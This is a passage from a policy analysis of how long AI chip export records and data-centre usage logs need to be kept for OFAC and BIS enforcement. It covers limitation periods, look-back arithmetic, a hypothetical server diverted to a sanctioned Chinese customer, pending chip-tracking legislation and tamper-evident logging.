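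The comparison could be distorted because companies may already have deleted some records from 2019 and early 2020, or may still review only five years of transactions out of habit. OFAC may also prefer newer cases. A low share of old violations would therefore be only weak evidence that few exist, but a high share would strongly suggest that the five-year limit had hidden many. Settlements come years after discovery, so much of the evidence will not be public until the 2030s unless OFAC releases discovery dates sooner. Even then, enforcement cases will not show violations that stay hidden for more than ten years.

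OFAC and BIS could answer part of the question now from their own files. For every matter, including those they closed with a warning or dropped as too old, they could publish, without names, the dates when the violation occurred, when the company and the government each discovered it, and when records were first demanded. This data would correct for the choice of which cases to publish and provide discovery dates in place of settlement dates.

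Only random checks could measure how many violations go undetected, and the sample need not be very large. If BIS traced 200 randomly chosen shipments and found diversion in ten, the true rate would probably lie between about 2% and 9%, which is imprecise but much better than any estimate from published cases. The checks would have to include shipments several years old, and BIS could trace those only if the sellers, resellers and data centres still had their records.

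## How long AI chip records must last to be of use in enforcement

A simple argument ties the retention period to the limitation period:

1. The government needs records to prove a violation.
2. It needs them until it begins a case.
3. Once the deadline for beginning a case has passed, nobody needs them for enforcement.

By this argument, companies could delete chip records five years after an ECRA violation and ten years after an IEEPA violation. All three statements are roughly true, but exceptions can add several years.

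### What a case needs, and until when

Smuggling cases depend only partly on chip records. In the six AI chip prosecutions, much of the evidence came from bank transfers and private messages. Prosecutors still need sales documents to link a server to its seller, but they can often get those from more than one company.

A case under the November 2026 rule on remote access depends far more on one company's files, because only the operator may know how much computing it supplied and to whom. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing at "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100 chips at one linked site and 500 at another, neither site passes the threshold of about 760 chips, but together they do. If one site has deleted its logs, the operator would look compliant from the other site's logs alone. Monthly bills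 could supply some of the missing information.

A company may not destroy a record once an agency has requested it, so the government usually stops depending on a retention rule before its case begins. But an agency that learns of a violation late may send its first request shortly before the deadline for bringing a case, so a safe retention period has to run almost to that deadline. Companies may also want the records for their own defence, for example to show that a licence covered a sale or that a customer deceived them.

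Records of conduct too old to punish can still help prove a newer violation. To charge an operator in 2034 with knowingly using an illegally exported chip, BIS would have to prove the illegal export, even if the export took place in 2027 and BIS could no longer penalise the exporter. Old records can also show what a company knew, as Graco's 1999 memos did. BIS can also consider old conduct when it decides on a licence application, where no limitation period applies.

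### The limitation period plus the look-back

The look-back is the time from the oldest record a case needs to the last violation. If the oldest record dates from time *r* and the last violation from time *v*, the look-back is *v* − *r*. With a limitation period of *L* years, the government can begin a case until *v* + *L*. The oldest record therefore has to last for

(*v* + *L*) − *r* = *L* + (*v* − *r*)

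or the limitation period plus the look-back.

This is the minimum for a rule that counts from the day a company creates the record. A rule that counts from a later date can require fewer years. If the period starts at the last violation, *L* years are enough, but an honest company does not know that a violation has happened. The period therefore has to start at something the company can observe, such as a sale, a resale or the last day a customer used the chips.

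Four of the cases above show how long the look-back can be.

| Case | Early record | Last violation | Look-back in years | Minimum with a five-year limit | Minimum with a ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Risk questionnaire, Jul 2012 | Sep 2014 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| Applied Materials | First discussions of the Korean plan, spring 2020 | Jul 2022 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Bosch | Mistaken compliance email, Aug 2020 | Sep 2024 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 14.1 |
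| Cadence | Email about the alias, May 2015 | Apr 2021 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 15.9 |

These look-backs are probably longer than usual, because agencies tend to describe old documents only when the documents matter. A case over one plainly illegal shipment might need records from only a few months before it. But violations in the OFAC and BIS samples typically lasted about two years, so records would have to last about seven years under ECRA and 12 under IEEPA just to reach back to the first illegal sale.

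### A server sold in 2026 and suspected in 2035

Suppose an American distributor lawfully sells an AI server to a company in Japan in June 2026. In June 2028 that company resells it to an American cloud firm with a data centre in Japan. From June 2029 to June 2031, the cloud firm uses it, along with several hundred similar servers, to supply computing to a Chinese company on OFAC's sanctions list. The cloud firm has no licence from BIS or OFAC, and the agencies first suspect it in June 2035.

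The next table assumes that the retention period starts and ends on the same dates for the invoice, the resale contract and the usage logs, and that everyone deletes files as soon as the rule allows.

| Clock starts at | Five-year rule | Ten-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| First sale, June 2026 | Ends June 2031; no records left in June 2035 | Ends June 2036; all records left |
| Resale, June 2028 | Ends June 2033; no records left | Ends June 2038; all records left |
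| Last use, June 2031 | Ends June 2036; all records left | Ends June 2041; all records left |

In this example, starting a five-year retention period at the last use instead of the first sale preserves records until the same day as doubling the period to ten years would. A five-year period that starts at the first sale is especially bad for usage logs because it ends just as the misuse does, so the rule would not protect the newest logs.

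A company might instead keep each record for five years from the day it was created. The invoice and the resale contract would then be gone by June 2035, but the logs from the last year of misuse would remain. Investigators could show whom the cloud firm supplied that year but would struggle to trace the servers to their sellers.

Whether the agencies could still bring a case depends on which act they want to punish. The first two rows below apply only if the sale or resale was itself illegal.

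| Act | ECRA, five years | IEEPA, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First sale, June 2026 | Too late since June 2031 | Possible until June 2036 |
| Resale, June 2028 | Too late since June 2033 | Possible until June 2038 |
| Start of misuse, June 2029 | Too late since June 2034 | Possible until June 2039 |
| End of misuse, June 2031 | Possible until June 2036 | Possible until June 2041 |

BIS would have at most a year to act, and perhaps no time at all. If the violation under the November rule is the change to a prohibited use, it happened in June 2029 and BIS is too late. BIS would then have to argue that the later use broke the law separately, perhaps because the firm knew by then that it was using the servers illegally. OFAC would have a much easier case, because each month of service to a sanctioned company could be a violation, and all of those months are recent enough to pursue.

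The last misuse comes five years after the first sale, so the invoice needs to last at least ten years under ECRA and 15 under IEEPA. A ten-year rule that starts at the first sale works in this example only because the agencies become suspicious in time to demand the files before June 2036. If they became suspicious in 2037, OFAC could still bring a case, but the invoice might be gone.

### What rules and proposals require now

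BIS's *Period of retention*, the general rule on export records, requires companies to keep them for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any *known* re-export, transfer or diversion, and any other end of the transaction. The five years therefore restart if the seller learns that the buyer has resold the server. If the distributor in the example never hears about the resale, it can delete its invoice in June 2031. Smugglers try to hide resales from sellers, so the period will tend not to restart in the cases where investigators most need it to.

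The Census Bureau's retention period for shipping documents does not restart. It runs for five years from the date of export, unless another agency requires longer, according to CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*.

Usage logs are harder to fit into these rules. The end of a customer's service might count as the end of the transaction, in which case the cloud firm would have to keep its records until June 2036. But until November 2026, export controls gave most operators little reason to log what remote customers did, so many older logs may already be gone.

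The November rule gives operators two reasons to keep better records. BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country indirectly owns or controls them. Ownership changes, so an operator needs to be able to show what it knew on a given date. A data centre that already supplied a significant volume of computing to such customers must also obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". Operators will need records of past service to work out whether this applies to them.

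According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers and applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. A second-hand buyer will therefore need papers that identify the chips as well as the server. The rule amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers record-keeping, so operators should check the amended text before relying on the general five-year period. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

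Congress may add location records through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put into the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the final defence bill contains the Act.

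The version that the U.S. House of Representatives published as an amendment in June would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be periodic inspections, written assurances from a trusted American company, or signals that show roughly where a chip is. Violations would count as ECRA violations, so the five-year limit would apply unless Congress changes it.

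The amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and "current end-user", and require sellers and others to supply the information it needs. The clause sets no period for keeping old entries, so a database that replaced each owner with the next would seem to comply, but it would be of little use for enforcement. In the example, it would show the cloud firm in 2035 and nothing about the Japanese company that had resold the server.

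The Senate's 2025 version of the bill would require licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. Such a report could also help preserve records. The company would then know about the diversion, which would restart the five years for which it must keep its records, and BIS could ask other companies for theirs.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's staff told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment.

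Research on AI logging deals more with how to keep records than with how long to keep them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, considers record-keeping highly feasible. It proposes no retention period, leaving that to each company's policies.

The retention periods under those policies can be very short. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Google keeps prompts that its systems flag as suspicious for 90 days, and its cloud audit logs for 30 to 400 days by default. None of these logs would have lasted long enough to be used in any of the cases in the OFAC or BIS samples.

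*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documents about high-risk AI systems for ten years, but automatic logs for only at least six months. The shorter period for logs makes sense on cost grounds, but in a remote-access case the logs could be the main evidence.

### When the violator holds the log

A retention rule depends on the company holding the evidence to obey it. In the example, the cloud firm that holds the usage logs is also the suspect. It could delete or alter the logs, or never record the Chinese customer's real name.

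Engineers can make alterations easy to detect. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The firm could hide the change by recalculating all the later codes, but if it sends the latest code to an outsider every day, the new codes won't match the ones it has already sent. The code reveals nothing about the customers, so even a competitor could hold it. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for monitoring autonomous systems, recommends this kind of log, along with timestamps from a trusted outside source and a record of who has handled the log.

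*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that secure audit logs predate current AI systems and that logging alone cannot meet oversight duties. A hash chain can reveal that entries are missing, but it cannot restore them or show that an entry was true when the firm wrote it.

Having the chip write the log would make entries harder to falsify, but the chip would need to withstand tampering by an owner who has physical possession of it for years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved both how secure existing tamper-evidence methods are and how to reconcile them with the performance that AI chips need.

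A duty to keep logs would at least make deleting them a violation. If the cloud firm had to keep its logs until June 2036 and deleted them in June 2033, BIS could in principle penalise the deletion until June 2038, two years after the deadline for penalising the misuse. BIS would only have to prove that the logs were missing. But the fine could be much smaller than one for the misuse, so a firm hiding serious misuse might still risk deleting its logs.

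Copies held by others, such as chipmakers and banks, are better protection. A January 2026 rule also requires applicants for certain chip licences to give BIS a list of remote users who are in China or several other countries, or whose parent companies are. That list is dated and the operator cannot alter it, although it covers only the customers the applicant declared. For usage logs, the operator could deposit an encrypted copy with one independent company and the key with another. Each would release what it held only in response to a legal demand.

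A longer retention period can stop the honest companies that deal with a smuggler from discarding evidence, though it may do little to make the smuggler keep any.

### Five years

Exporters already have systems for keeping records for five years, and the period matches the ECRA limit. A longer period costs more, requires companies to protect more confidential information, and may add little if investigators find most violations sooner.

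Storing chip records for ten years would probably cost less than the staff time to secure, search and review them. *ARC-2* estimates that a system taking one reading a second produces about 150 million entries in five years for each thing it measures. If each entry takes 100 bytes (an assumption), ten years of logs for an eight-chip server would fill only about 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Logs for 100,000 chips over the same period would fill about three petabytes, or less than one terabyte with hourly readings.

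Confidentiality is a better reason to delete logs. Prompts and model outputs can contain trade secrets and private conversations, and a theft does more damage if the operator has kept ten years of them rather than a month's worth. An enforcement log can leave out prompts and outputs, because investigators can show that a customer passed BIS's threshold if they know who the customer was, which chips it used and when. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, so the operator may also need to record a category for each job, but it can still delete the prompts and outputs.

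The known cases support keeping records for five years. Of the four early records in the look-back table, all but the Cadence email were less than five years old when the company recognised the problem or investigators demanded its files. All six chip-smuggling prosecutions also began well within five years.

But the public rarely learns of cases that fail because somebody deleted the records, or of violations found after the limitation period has ended. A five-year retention period would make both problems harder to notice.

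### Ten years

At the time of sale, a seller often cannot tell which limitation period will apply, because an unlisted buyer may turn out to belong to a sanctioned company. A seller that keeps all its records for ten years, as OFAC already requires for transactions its rules cover, does not have to guess.

Few chip cases are likely to involve sanctions, so OFAC would never need most of the extra records. This is a fair objection to making every data centre keep detailed logs for ten years. It is a weaker objection to keeping invoices and contracts that long, because deciding which ones OFAC's rule covers could cost more than keeping them all.

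The pending bills to extend the ECRA limit are another reason to wait before deleting any records, since records deleted now could not be recovered if Congress extends it.

Companies can reasonably object to paying to comply with a law that Congress may never pass. BIS could answer much of this objection by drafting a longer record-keeping rule now and putting it into effect on the same day as the new limit, which OFAC did not do. But waiting for Congress would not work for usage logs if operators delete them after a year or less.

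The strongest reason to require companies to keep records for ten years is concealment. A scheme as well prepared as the one alleged in the New York case, with its fake servers, might stay hidden much longer than an ordinary mistake. A ten-year rule would most affect companies like Super Micro and Nvidia, whose compliance records and sales records, respectively, were outside the buyer's control. The rule could therefore preserve evidence even if the people behind a scheme kept no incriminating records themselves.

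Even a ten-year retention period can be too short if it starts when a company creates the record. With a two-year look-back, records must last seven years to cover the five-year ECRA limit and twelve years to cover the ten-year IEEPA limit. If Congress extends the ECRA limit to ten years, export-control records will also need to last twelve years.

### Longer than ten years

Chip records also have uses beyond prosecution. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) argues that Commerce should have to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. Inspectors checking a limit on computing power would need to know how many chips a country had, including those that arrived long before the treaty. The records would also help BIS trace a random sample of old shipments to estimate how many had been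 diverted.

This history becomes less valuable as chips fail or become obsolete. There may also never be a treaty, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies and thieves. Rehman argues the point briefly and does not discuss these problems.

Treaty inspectors would mainly need each chip's serial number, owners and locations, with the date of every change, so a treaty would not require ten years of usage logs. Even a few dozen entries per chip would take up very little space and contain nothing about what customers had computed. Commerce could keep this record beyond a chip's working life, while operators could delete their detailed logs much sooner.

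Old digital records also need maintenance. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who copies a log today and waits for a quantum computer that can forge its digital signatures. The attacker could then produce a false log, or a guilty company could claim that the real one was forged. Whoever holds the log can prevent this by adding signatures made with a newer method before the old ones become breakable, but has to do so again whenever that method ages.
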